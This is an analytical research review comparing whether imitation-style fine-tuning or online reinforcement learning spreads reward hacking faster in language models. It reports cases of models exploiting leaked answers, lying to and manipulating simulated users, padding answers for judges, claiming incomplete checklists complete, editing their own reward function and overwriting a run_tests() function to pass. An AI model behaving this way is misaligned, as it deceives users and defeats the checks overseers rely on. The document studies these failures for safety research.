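The imitation arm trained for only one round, while the reinforcement learning arm continued well into the period when hacking dominates. A model that trains longer on an exploitable reward will usually hack more under either method, so the table doesn't show which method spreads the exploit faster per update or per sample.

In the BigMath run, the hacking ratio reached 92% at step 20, only ten steps after the imitation arm branched off. The paper doesn't give the size of the imitation subset, but if it held 5,000 answers, five epochs in batches of 128 would come to about 200 gradient updates. Imitation would then have had many more updates than the online arm and still spread the exploit much less. But the subset size is a guess, and one step of reinforcement learning may use far more samples than one fine-tuning update. On code, the ratio reached 81%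 only at step 300, so the online arm may simply have had much more training there.

The online reinforcement learning run has both a higher reward and a higher hacked share, and we don't know how much of the difference in hacked share comes from the difference in reward. If the researchers had tested that run when its loophole accuracy passed 46% on BigMath, we could compare hacked shares at equal reward.

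#### The dataset sets the share

Wang and colleagues built the imitation arm as a baseline for their own method, which replaces the random subset with one chosen by a detector. For each answer, the detector computes how training on it would change a few selected layers of the model. It sorts these "fingerprints" into two clusters and labels each cluster by inspecting 16 examples. On BigMath, 88% of the answers it selected were honest by the hint-swapping test, compared with 71% for an earlier detector, TRACE.

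After fine-tuning on these subsets, the estimated hacked share was 19% for the new detector and 26% for TRACE, compared with 12% and 29% in the datasets themselves. The match is fairly close, given that one pair of figures comes from training problems and the other from test problems, and it is what we'd expect if imitation roughly reproduces the mixture it is given. The derivation was wrong about the pass rate. Perfect imitation would raise it to 100%, but loophole accuracy on new problems rose by only about four points after random selection, so five epochs of fine-tuning fell far short of perfect imitation on those problems.

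The study also includes an unplanted loophole: a model can earn the reward on multiple-choice logic questions by guessing. Test accuracy started at 45.6%, rose to 48.3% after random-subset imitation and fell to 44.3% under continued reinforcement learning. The ordering is the same as on BigMath, but with 230 test questions these figures are about 105, 111 and 102 correct answers, and the differences are too small to rely on.

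### Pleasing a simulated user

Williams and colleagues trained four kinds of chatbot on simulated user ratings. One was the booking assistant that learned to lie, and the others handled therapy-like talk, advice about a risky action, and political questions. The exploit is judge exploitation. The ratings had built-in weaknesses, such as simulated users who gave high marks to a chatbot that encouraged their drinking or gambling.

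Most of their runs used an iterated form of Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which raises the probability of outputs marked good and lowers that of outputs marked bad. In each iteration:

1. The current model holds a batch of conversations, typically 160 per environment.
2. A second language model, playing the user, rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations become the good examples, and the worst-rated sixteenth become the bad ones. The middle seven eighths go unused.
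4. The model trains on these examples for one epoch.

160 conversations give 10 good examples and 10 bad ones. Williams and colleagues chose this indirect method because language models asked to act as users were very bad at giving an occasional thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Their expert iteration runs followed the same steps but fine-tuned the latest model only on the top-rated conversations. They report that this gave similar results but "seemed to lead to slower and less reliable convergence", so they switched to KTO.

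That remark is essentially the whole comparison. The runs were early experiments, and the paper gives no hack-rate curve for expert iteration, no number of runs and no budget. It is also unclear what "slower" means for manipulation. In many of these environments the best-rated behavior was the harmful one, so slow progress on ratings probably meant slow progress towards manipulation. But expert iteration could have produced just as much manipulation at any given rating and only taken longer to get there. A developer who trains until ratings level off, as Williams and colleagues did, would then see no less manipulation with the slower method.

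The comparison also leaves out some of the differences between imitation and online reinforcement learning. Both methods drew fresh conversations once per iteration and then trained on that fixed set, so KTO was only partly online here. The main difference between the two methods was that only KTO trained on the worst-rated conversations.

Those conversations matter more here than they would with a test suite, which normally passes a sound solution to a coding problem and so rejects few honest successes. In the booking task, users tended to give low ratings to an assistant that admitted the booking had failed. The worst-rated conversations would therefore include many honest ones, and KTO would push the model away from honesty as well as towards lying, while expert iteration can only push it towards lying. This is a plausible reason for KTO's greater speed, although the paper doesn't test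 it. If it is right, the result may not carry over to verifiers that accept most honest work.

Both methods also share a strict cut-off, which can make a rare exploit common in the training data before any training takes place. The cut-off keeps the top sixteenth (6.25%) of conversations, however good or bad they are. In one set of KTO runs, only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, and the model still learned to target them while behaving normally with everyone else. If every conversation with a vulnerable user were manipulative and landed in the top sixteenth, manipulation would make up 2% of all conversations but 32% (2/6.25) of the good examples.

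Williams and colleagues expected manipulation to emerge whatever the method, because flawed feedback is its root cause. They also expected stronger optimizers, especially ones that explore better, to make the manipulation more effective. The similar end results fit that view, and the difference in speed doesn't contradict it.

### Weak and strong test suites

He, Choi and colleagues (2025) came closer to ordinary coding practice in *HARDTESTGEN*. They generated harder tests for competition programming problems and examined whether better tests lead to better models under both rejection sampling and GRPO. Both experiments started from Qwen3-4B and used the same 105 problems for evaluation.

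They had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write programs for problems of known difficulty, then compared each test suite's verdicts with the official ones. TACO, an existing dataset whose tests come from a language model, accepted few wrong programs on the easiest problems, but 82% of the programs it accepted on the hardest ones were wrong. The new tests cut that to 44%. If every wrong program that was accepted counts as an exploit, these percentages are hacked shares, and they support the earlier assumption that exploits concentrate on hard prompts. Most of these programs were probably not deliberate cheats. About 30% of the incorrect programs from the language models were simply too slow.

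The reinforcement learning experiment compared the weak and strong test suites directly, on about 5,000 problems with identical settings. For rejection sampling, He et al. sampled five attempts per problem, labeled them using only the strong tests, and built three datasets of about 5,000 attempts each: all correct, all incorrect, and randomly chosen. They did not build a dataset filtered by the weak tests.

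| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Imitation, correct attempts only | 36.0% | 60.0% |
| Imitation, random attempts | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| Imitation, incorrect attempts only | 34.0% | 54.9% |
| GRPO, weak tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| GRPO, strong tests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

So the experiment can show how much a weak verifier hurts performance under GRPO, but not under imitation. It measured only the share of problems solved, not the number of exploits among the programs accepted during training. A drop in performance could mean that the model learned to cheat or to write sloppy code, or it could be ordinary noise.

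Training only on incorrect attempts is a kind of worst case for imitation, but the resulting model solved only two percentage points fewer problems on the first attempt than the one trained on correct attempts, or about two problems out of 105. Imitating a few thousand unrelated bugs seems to teach a model very little that it can reuse. An exploit that works the same way every time, like copying a leaked answer, ought to teach it more.

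### The same number of samples

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) is the best-controlled comparison of the two methods, but it did not measure exploits. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on counting puzzles such as "take the numbers in this range, keep the primes, add 3, and give the median". Each puzzle has one integer answer, which a program checks exactly. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning and GRPO received the same 100 prompts, and each drew 19,200 samples. Chaudhry tuned rejection-sampling fine-tuning with 27 trial runs and left GRPO on a published recipe, so that a poorly tuned baseline could not explain the result.

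| Prompts and method | Samples trained on | Gradient updates | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, imitation | 13,834 | 6,920 | 65.9% |
| Easy, GRPO | 19,200 | 300 | 74.3% |
| Mixed difficulty, imitation | 7,961 | 1,992 | 69.6% |
| Mixed difficulty, GRPO | 19,200 | 300 | 78.8% |

The base model scored 67.3% before training. GRPO raised this score much more than one round of imitation, which barely changed it, even though GRPO used the same number of samples and made far fewer updates. These results are averages over three runs. Chaudhry chose the two comparisons in the table after seeing the test results. A third comparison, planned in advance, used only the 73 prompts that the base model sometimes solved. GRPO scored 10.9 points higher than imitation on it, but also drew more samples.

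Both methods reinforce answers based only on the verifier's score, so each would learn an exploit as fast as it learns correct answers if the exploit were equally common and equally hard to learn. Chaudhry's result is therefore indirect evidence that GRPO would spread such an exploit faster than single-round imitation, per sample and per update. GRPO would also gain more reward during training, so the result doesn't show which method would spread the exploit further at equal reward.

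GRPO's gains came mostly from hard problems. On the hard third of the test set, the base model scored 29%, the imitation arms between 23% and 30%, and GRPO on mixed prompts 58%. The imitation arms had few hard samples to train on, because Chaudhry kept every correct sample and most of those came from easy prompts; only 595 of the 7,961 kept samples in the mixed set came from hard ones. With a leaky verifier, this shortage would offer some protection against exploits, since they make up more of the accepted samples on hard prompts. Chaudhry suggests that a cap on samples per prompt might close some of the accuracy gap, but it would probably also remove some of that protection.

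Part of the gap also comes from stale samples. When Chaudhry ran three rounds of imitation on the 73 prompts, sampling from the latest model each time, accuracy rose by 3.2 points, about 30% of GRPO's lead. Chaudhry treats the gain as only suggestive, because rerunning the same evaluation on a different machine could change accuracy by up to 2.3 points. Xiong and colleagues, whose RAFT loop refreshes its samples much more often, found imitation competitive with GRPO. The large difference in speed may therefore be specific to imitation from one old batch, and may shrink when samples are refreshed more often.

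### Tampering and special-casing

None of these experiments measured test tampering or special-casing, the exploits that coding teams worry about most, so there is no matched comparison with known budgets for either. The evidence on them comes from running one method at a time or one after the other. Khalifa and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned models on data containing a few hacks and then applied reinforcement learning, which amplified the hacking. This shows the effect of adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, but not what another round of imitation would have done instead.

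Comparisons of "offline" and "online" training for code may not involve imitation. COBALT, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Bridging Online and Offline RL*, collects unfinished coding sessions from a frozen model and then trains the current model to write the next program in each session. It uses GRPO for these updates, as does the fully online method it was compared with. The two differ in where the earlier turns of the session came from. After three rounds of feedback, the model trained with COBALT solved 34.9% of a set of new problems, against 30.5% for the model trained fully online. The comparison covers only accuracy, but Chen and colleagues also found models hard-coding wrong test cases, a form of special-casing, when the feedback contained errors.

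#### What a toy model predicts

A small simulation suggests that how fast an exploit spreads under each method depends on the exploit. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted the right answer and one planted wrong answer for each problem. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of verifier errors constant. At the start, wrong answers made up about 13% of accepted answers, averaged over problems.

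Li and colleagues then measured how much online training changed that share. They did not train an imitation arm, but perfect imitation would leave the share unchanged, so its starting value also serves as a baseline for ideal imitation.

Under GRPO with eight samples per problem, the share fell by about 10 percentage points when each wrong answer passed on only one problem, but rose by 66 points when the same wrong answer passed on every problem. The difference arises because all the problems share the model's parameters. If the verifier accepts "17" on only one problem, the model gets no reward when it answers "17" to any of the other 63, and training makes "17" less likely everywhere, including on the problem where it would have passed. This doesn't happen when the verifier accepts "17" on every problem. Giving each problem its own copy of the network removed the effect.

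Overwriting a test file works on nearly every task in a typical coding environment, so it resembles the answer that passes everywhere, while a bug that one problem's tests miss resembles the answer that passes once. Li and colleagues hypothesize that this difference may explain a disagreement in the literature, but nobody has measured the relevant quantity in a language model. Khalifa and colleagues studied edits to the test file and saw reinforcement learning amplify hacking. Zhang's 2026 comparison of leaky and hardened test suites, which Li and colleagues discuss, suggested that the wrong programs a trained model writes are ones the base model already wrote.

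If they are right, a matched test would find that online training spreads test tampering much faster than imitation does, and perhaps reduces accidental errors that imitation would keep. The outcome for special-casing is harder to predict, because the memorized values differ from task to task but the habit of memorizing them is the same, and the toy model covers only identical wrong answers. The toy model's results also depended on the learning rate. With exact gradients and the two largest rates, even the answer that worked on a single problem spread. A real imitation run also shares parameters between prompts, so it would not match the ideal baseline exactly.

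#### Which online method?

A matched test would also need more than one online method. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared GRPO, DAPO and RLOO on models that handle images as well as text. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that drops prompts whose samples all pass or all fail. RLOO compares each sample with the average of the others and skips GRPO's division by the standard deviation. GRPO was the most resistant to hacking at both model sizes tested, and RLOO was persistently vulnerable. DAPO did about as badly as RLOO in the 2-billion-parameter model and about as well as GRPO in the 8-billion one. In the smaller model, RLOO also gained reward fastest and GRPO slowest, so some of the difference in hacking may be due to learning speed. A study that compared imitation with RLOO could easily get a different result from one that used GRPO.

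The table sets out what the four two-method studies held fixed and what they found.

| Study | Same in both arms | Different between arms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, leaked answers | Base model, tasks, verifier | Length of training, number of sampling rounds | Estimated hacked share on BigMath 30% after imitation, 92% after reinforcement learning; on code 71% and 80% |
| Williams and colleagues, simulated users | Type of task, rating-based selection | Use of the worst-rated conversations; budgets for expert iteration not reported | Similar manipulation; expert iteration slower and less reliable, with no figures |
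| He and colleagues, competition code | Base model, evaluation problems | Training problems, budgets; weak tests used only with GRPO | Exploits not measured; weak tests lowered accuracy under GRPO |
| Chaudhry, counting puzzles | Base model, prompts, verifier, 19,200 samples | Gradient updates, use of failed samples, freshness of samples | Exploits not measured; GRPO 8.4 to 9.2 points more accurate |

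## Judges and reward models under equal selection pressure

A test suite can't rank programs that all pass, whereas graded scores from a judge model, or from a reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer, leave few ties. If an honest answer scores 8.1 and a padded one scores 8.2, a filter that keeps only the top scorer discards the honest answer. In the next round, padded answers are more common, and an honest one is even less likely to score highest in its batch.

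Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained one model online against two kinds of check, pass/fail and graded. The model had to decide whether an access-control policy allows an action and cite the features that explain the decision. A program could compute the truly relevant features exactly, so the researchers could measure each explanation's true quality. The pass/fail check looked only at the decision. Nearly every output passed from early in training, 137 of 150 updates carried no training signal, and true quality barely moved, from 0.731 to 0.714. The graded check rewarded citing enough features to settle the decision and ignored superfluous ones. Its score rose to 0.940 while true quality fell to 0.667, because the model learned to add unnecessary features. One explanation late in training cited eight features when only three mattered.

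The pass/fail check did little damage here mainly because it taught the model so little.

### How far best-of-n moves a model

With graded scores, filtered self-imitation often means fine-tuning on the best of n sampled answers to each prompt. Suppose no two answers tie, and let u be the fraction of the model's answers that score no higher than a given one. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derive how selection changes that answer's probability. If each individual answer is rare, the factor is

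n · uⁿ⁻¹.

With n = 16, a median answer becomes about 2,000 times rarer, and an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times more common.

The KL divergence from the starting model is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers. That is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u, and for the best of n draws the average of ln u is −1/n. So

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16 the distance is 1.84 nats, the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural.

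*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The bound is close when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the n. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Selection can at most make the good answer certain, so the distance never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n gets. Pass/fail checks have a similar ceiling, which was 0.92 nats in the earlier example with a 40% pass rate. A graded score has no such early ceiling, because there are nearly always answers that score above the current average.

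If a model imitates its best-of-16 answers perfectly in each round, the fraction of answers scoring below a given level falls from u to u¹⁶ after one round and to (u¹⁶)¹⁶ = u²⁵⁶ after two. In general, k rounds of best-of-n give the same model as selecting once from nᵏ of the original model's answers, a fact Sessa and colleagues use to build their training method. Three rounds of best-of-16 therefore equal one best-of-4,096 selection, at a distance of 7.32 nats from the original model.

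In the worst case, every exploit outscores every honest answer, so selection picks an exploit whenever the samples include at least one. If exploits start as a fraction f of outputs, they make up a fraction 1 − (1 − f)^(16ᵏ) after k rounds.

| Rounds of best-of-16 | Same as the best of | KL from the start | Hack rate, starting at 5% | Starting at 1% | Starting at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.84 | 56% | 15% | 1.6% |
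| 2 | 256 | 4.55 | over 99.9% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 4,096 | 7.32 | about 100% | about 100% | 98% |

Under a pass/fail check, perfect imitation did not change the share of hacked answers on each prompt. With a judge or reward model, that share rises every round as hacked answers displace good ones. An answer that beat 99% of the original model's output is more common after one round but has almost disappeared after three.

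These derivations assume perfect imitation, which real fine-tuning doesn't achieve. They also assume that exploits score at the very top of the scale. If the best honest answers outscore the exploits, the same arithmetic implies that selection eventually removes the exploits.

### One reward model, two methods

To compare methods fairly, researchers need a measure of true quality that is easy to compute and that training does not optimize. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on those labels. The researchers then optimized a language model against each proxy, either with PPO or by best-of-n selection, and scored the results with the gold model. They measured how much true quality each method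 gains or loses as it raises the proxy score, but did not count exploits.

Writing d for the square root of the KL, they found that two different curves fit the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. The fitted values depend on both the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed it with a run up to n = 60,000.

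True quality rises, peaks and then falls under both best-of-n and PPO, but PPO needed far more KL to produce either the gain or the decline. The fitted formulas also imply a gentler decline for PPO. If they hold far enough past the peak, best-of-n has lost its entire gain at 4 times the KL of its peak, and PPO at about 7.4 times.

Part of PPO's extra KL comes from drift unrelated to the score, which makes KL a poor measure for comparing the methods. Each PPO step starts from wherever the previous step left the model, whereas best-of-n only reweights answers the starting model already gives. At equal proxy score, PPO at first had a larger gap between proxy and gold score than best-of-n, meaning that more of its apparent progress was false, but it later peaked at a higher gold score. On this evidence, a developer who stops early would prefer best-of-n and one who stops exactly at the peak would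 prefer PPO, although developers can't tell where the peak is without a gold model.

This test's main weakness for comparing how fast training methods spread exploits is that best-of-n trains no model, and its distance comes from the formula. A model fine-tuned on the winning answers would also drift in irrelevant directions, and might score well below those answers. Gao and colleagues therefore compared real reinforcement learning with an idealized form of imitation. They also considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model actively, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

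### Later tests with trained models on both sides

Sessa and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison. On a summarization task, they trained a model towards its own best-of-8 distribution in three ways, all with the same reward model. The first imitated the best of every eight samples from the starting model. The second used a policy gradient on fresh samples from the current model, rewarding answers for their rank among the starting model's answers. The third mixed the two losses equally. Pure imitation lagged behind on reward, while the mixture did about as well as the policy gradient. This agrees with Chaudhry's finding that GRPO learned more from the same number of samples than one round of imitation did. But Sessa and colleagues reported only the score they were optimizing, so the slower rise under imitation could mean less learning, less exploitation, or both.

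They also tested a repeated version of the mixture, which always trains toward the best of two samples from a slowly updated copy of the model. On a 7-billion-parameter model, it reached higher reward at a given KL than REINFORCE, a plain policy-gradient method, at each of four penalty strengths. Partial imitation seems to keep some of best-of-n's ability to raise reward with little KL, though there was again no gold score to check whether higher reward meant better responses.

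In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured true performance with a gold model. Both main arms used the same loss, which raises the probability of the better answer in a pair relative to the worse one. The online arm sampled new pairs from the current model and used a proxy preference model to label them, while the offline arm learned from a fixed dataset of pairs. Across four datasets, true performance rose and then fell in both arms, but the online arm performed better at equal KL and peaked higher.

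This result differs from the earlier one, in which reinforcement learning lagged at equal KL distance, but the two studies used different baselines. Gao and colleagues compared online training with perfect selection from the model's own answers, whereas Tang and colleagues compared it with training on old pairs. The higher online peaks are also better evidence than the KL comparison, because peaks in true quality can be compared directly across training methods. Tang and colleagues also gave offline training some advantage by pooling its results across many hyper-parameter settings while using one fixed setting for online training.

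The two main arms used different reward signals, however. The gold model had labelled the offline pairs, so the offline arm had no proxy to exploit and could only overfit a finite dataset. A fairer offline arm reused every pair that the online run had generated, with the proxy's labels, in shuffled order. Only the order differed, yet this arm still did worse than the online arm on most datasets.

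Tang and colleagues then replaced the paired loss with imitation of the better of two answers. Online imitation generally beat imitation of the old dataset, except on a set of chatbot comparisons, where the two were about equal. Offline imitation closely matched the online version when it used shuffled samples from an online run. For imitation, therefore, which samples the model learned from mattered much more than when it saw them. The paired loss also makes the worse answers less likely, and it seems to depend more on whether the model would still give those answers. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) proposes a related explanation, that offline methods over-optimize because they limit the model's drift only on old samples.

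The shape of the curve doesn't reliably show which method produced it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula to results from methods that train directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. The formula fit well, but a quadratic in d, the best-of-n shape, had a similar error.

Aouad and colleagues removed even more of the difference in a newer version of the gold-model design, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They compared best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, against exponential tilting, which reweights sampled answers into the distribution that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would reach if it worked perfectly. With M comparisons in the proxy's training data, the best achievable gold score grew like √log M under both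 procedures, and the fit was almost equally good (R² of 0.992 and 0.991 for the smallest proxy). They compared idealized procedures and did not train a language model against the proxies, but the result suggests that much of the gap Gao and colleagues saw came from the path PPO takes during optimization rather than from its objective.

Their theory also implies that the KL budget for selection against a judge should grow in step with log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Another round of perfect best-of-16 adds about 2.77 nats (ln 16), so by this rule each extra round needs a proxy trained on roughly 16 times as many comparisons.

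All of these tests kept the judge fixed during training. Retraining it between rounds on the model's latest answers helps up to a point. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimization shrank from one iteration to the next, but the improvement levelled off after about three. Restarting from the base model each time, as Singh and colleagues did in their version of expert iteration, was the most robust choice.

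### Weak judges in online training

Newer work has replaced the single reward score with a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt that a judge model checks one by one, so researchers can see which criteria were wrongly credited. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 updates, they examined the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. They counted a credit as wrong only if three stronger judges all rejected it, a conservative test.

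| Training judge | Domain | Wrong share of new credits |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medical | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medical | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Strong | Science | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Before training, wrong credits made up only 10% of all the weak judge's verdicts on medical answers and 20% on science answers. These percentages have a different denominator from the training figures, but the contrast still shows that an audit of an untrained model's answers is a poor guide to the judge errors that training will exploit. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Wrong medical credits grew nearly the same amount in models of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

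The exploits relied on ordinary grading mistakes. The weak judge accepted answers that met one half of a two-part criterion, credited claims that an answer only implied, or accepted answers that were only on the right general topic. During training, the model triggered these errors more often, but their mix hardly changed and the model did not progress to cleverer exploits. Selection on existing variation would produce this pattern. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often.

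Even when a judge marks every rubric item correctly, the score can mislead if the rubric omits something important. In the medical run with the strong judge, evaluators using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric the same evaluators preferred the original model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, and very little penalized errors or padding. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. Arunkumar and colleagues saw the same padding under their graded check.

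Some online runs collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe one trained against a judge that was easily fooled by phrases that open a chain of reasoning. In that run, 94% of outputs became the words "Thought Process:" with no solution after them. In another experiment, on mathematics problems, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly to empty answers, and the behavior became fixed within about 170 steps.

The second of these judges gave only a pass or a fail, so collapse doesn't require a graded score. A blank answer that passes on every problem can beat honest attempts that sometimes fail. How reliably an exploit works also matters a great deal. Gupta and Joshi also report a controlled arithmetic experiment in which the checker was set to accept wrong answers that contained a particular word. When the word was "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only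 half the time.

Neither the rubric experiments nor the experiments in which runs collapsed included an imitation arm. They show how far online training can exploit a weak judge, but not whether best-of-n fine-tuning with the same judge would exploit it as far, or how quickly. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, which is a weakness if runs vary as much as they did in the mathematics experiment, where half collapsed.

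### Equal distance and equal cost

Two models at the same distance from their starting point can take very different amounts of compute to train. With perfect imitation, for example, several schedules that differ in compute produce exactly the same model, equivalent to best-of-4,096 sampling, with the same hack rate and the same distance of 7.32 nats.

| Schedule | Samples per prompt | Fine-tuning rounds |
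|---|---|---|
| Best of 4,096, once | 4,096 | 1 |
| Best of 16, three times | 48 | 3 |
| Best of 2, twelve times | 24 | 12 |

The last schedule needs about 170 times fewer samples than the first. In practice, one winner per prompt can't teach a model a whole distribution, so the schedules with many rounds would need more samples than this and would accumulate fitting errors. Still, sampling more often from the latest model gives more selection per sample, and therefore more exploitation if the judge's highest scores are wrong. Online training has the same advantage because it draws new samples at every step.

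In reinforcement learning, too, a given KL doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of training. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of PPO steps, so reaching four times the KL took about twice as many steps. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that reaching the same KL can take more steps with a penalty.

Comparing methods at equal distance from the starting model shows only how much true quality each delivers at that distance. That matters to a developer who fears losing the model's other abilities. Best-of-n both improved and over-optimized faster per nat than PPO. But PPO could still reach a badly hacked model first in samples, updates or computing time, since the matched curves leave out all three.

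## How a rare exploit is first found

Both methods learn only from outputs the model has produced, so neither can reinforce an exploit that never turns up in its samples. If each output is an exploit with probability h, independently of the others, the chance that N outputs include at least one exploit is

1 − (1 − h)^N.

Suppose a run visits 3,200 prompts and h, the chance that a single output contains the exploit, is 1 in 10,000. The chance of sampling the exploit at least once is 27% with one output per prompt and 99.4% with 16.

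| Starting frequency of the exploit | 3,200 samples | 51,200 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | about 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 27% | 99.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 40% |

The gap between the two columns comes entirely from the number of samples. A self-imitation run that draws 51,200 outputs from a frozen model is as likely to find the exploit as an online run that draws the same number while h stays constant. If a comparison gives one method more samples, that method has more chances to find the exploit, and more rollouts per prompt do lead to an earlier onset.

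If an exploit appears in a fraction h of outputs, about 3/h samples give a 95% chance of finding it. For an exploit that appears once in 10,000 outputs, that is 30,000 samples. By the same rule, if 10,000 outputs contain no exploit, h could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000.

In online reinforcement learning, h, the probability that an output uses the exploit, can change after every update because each update alters the model that produces the next batch. In self-imitation, it can change only between rounds. Consider an online run with 256 outputs per update and a starting h of 1 in 10,000. If h stays constant, the chance of having sampled the exploit reaches 95% after about 117 updates. If training on other outputs happens to double h every 25 updates, it reaches 95% after about 53. Training can also make the exploit rarer before the model ever produces it. If h halves every 25 updates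 because the model is getting better at honest solutions, the chance of finding the exploit within 200 updates is only 61%.

A sampled exploit must also get through the filter. Suppose 64 attempts at an easy problem yield 60 honest passes and one exploit, and the developer keeps 10 passes at random. The exploit has a 16% chance of entering the dataset. GRPO would use it, but with a weight of only 0.22, because nearly all the other attempts passed too. Under either method, the first exploit found has more effect on hard problems, where there are few honest passes.

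### Searching harder within expert iteration

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) ran the main test of exploration within self-imitation, reported in *Honesty to Subterfuge*. They trained GPT-4o-mini on tasks that reward only cheating, and compared two ways of generating the training data. In one, the model got a single attempt at each task. In the other, it got up to five attempts in the same conversation, and after each failure it saw its reward and had to reflect on how to do better.

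They adapted five tasks from an earlier study, in rough order of seriousness:

1. Agree with a user's stated philosophical views.
2. Give bad poems a passing grade because the user would be upset otherwise.
3. Claim that a checklist is complete when it isn't, although a note in the file warns that the user will double-check.
4. Do the same with a checklist that lacks the note.
5. Edit a mock copy of the model's own reward function.

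McKee-Reid and colleagues trained the model on the first four tasks in order, for one round each, and used the fifth only as a test. Both arms had the same budget of output tokens on each task, so the reflection arm started fewer conversations to make room for its extra attempts. They stopped a run at any task that yielded fewer than 10 accepted samples. They ran each arm three times.

Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini never cheated on the fourth task in 10,240 independent single attempts, but it cheated in 2% of the conversations that allowed reflection. Each conversation contains several attempts, but even with ten per conversation, 2% would be 0.2% per attempt, about seven times the highest rate consistent with zero in 10,240. Reflection therefore raised the per-attempt rate h as well as adding attempts. To do this, the model needed to see its reward, which is impossible in a single-attempt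 setup but often possible for a coding agent that can rerun failing tests.

The numbers of accepted samples show where the search paid off:

| Training task | Output-token budget | Single attempts, runs 1–3 | With reflection, runs 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical agreement | 100,000 | 336, 310, 282 | 91, 81, 71 |
| Flattery about poems | 500,000 | 20, 10, 59 | 70, 56, 35 |
| Checklist with note | 1,500,000 | stopped, stopped, 19 | 12, 45, 5 (stopped) |
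| Checklist without note | 100,000 | none, none, 342 | 78, 144, none |

Reflection wasted tokens and produced far fewer samples on the easy first task, where the untrained model already cheated about 61% of the time. It usually produced more samples on the harder tasks.

In two of the three reflection runs, the final model edited its reward function in rare cases, but it never did so in the single-attempt runs. This is weak evidence that reflection causes tampering. With three runs of each kind, chance would put both tampering runs in the reflection group one time in five. Two of the single-attempt runs also stopped before any training on the checklists, so only one completed the curriculum that might have led to tampering.

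That third single-attempt run shows what imitation can do after a lucky find. After the flattery task, its model cheated on the checklist with the note in 2 of 1,024 test attempts, compared with 1 of 1,024 in each of the other two runs. The difference is negligible, but the token budget would yield about 19 accepted samples at the higher rate and 9 or 10 at the lower rate, close to the cut-off of 10. The third run passed the cut-off and fine-tuned its model on 19 samples. Cheating on the other checklist then rose from 1.1% to 84.7%.

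Once filtered self-imitation has a few examples of a rare exploit, it can spread the exploit very quickly, at least to a nearly identical task. The experiment made this easier by accepting only exploits, so the model was not also trained on honest solutions. In a real coding run, 19 exploits might be mixed with thousands of honest programs. McKee-Reid and colleagues also had no online reinforcement learning arm, so their experiment compares two ways of searching within imitation and cannot show whether imitation or online reinforcement learning searches better.

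### Online training finds an overwritable test

The clearest example from online reinforcement learning uses LeetCode problems and a grader with a mistake that a developer could easily make. The tests were in a function called run_tests(), which the grader called after running the model's code. A model could replace the real tests by defining its own run_tests(). The prompt included the function's name but not the fact that the model could overwrite it.

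The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 200 updates, each using 16 attempts at each of 16 problems (256 outputs). They counted an output as a hack only if the program passed the model's own test function but failed the real tests. The hack rate on test problems rose from about 0% to about 79%. In another 14% of outputs, the program was correct but the model still overwrote the tests. The hack rate stayed at about 0% in models trained without the loophole, so ordinary coding training did not produce the hacking.

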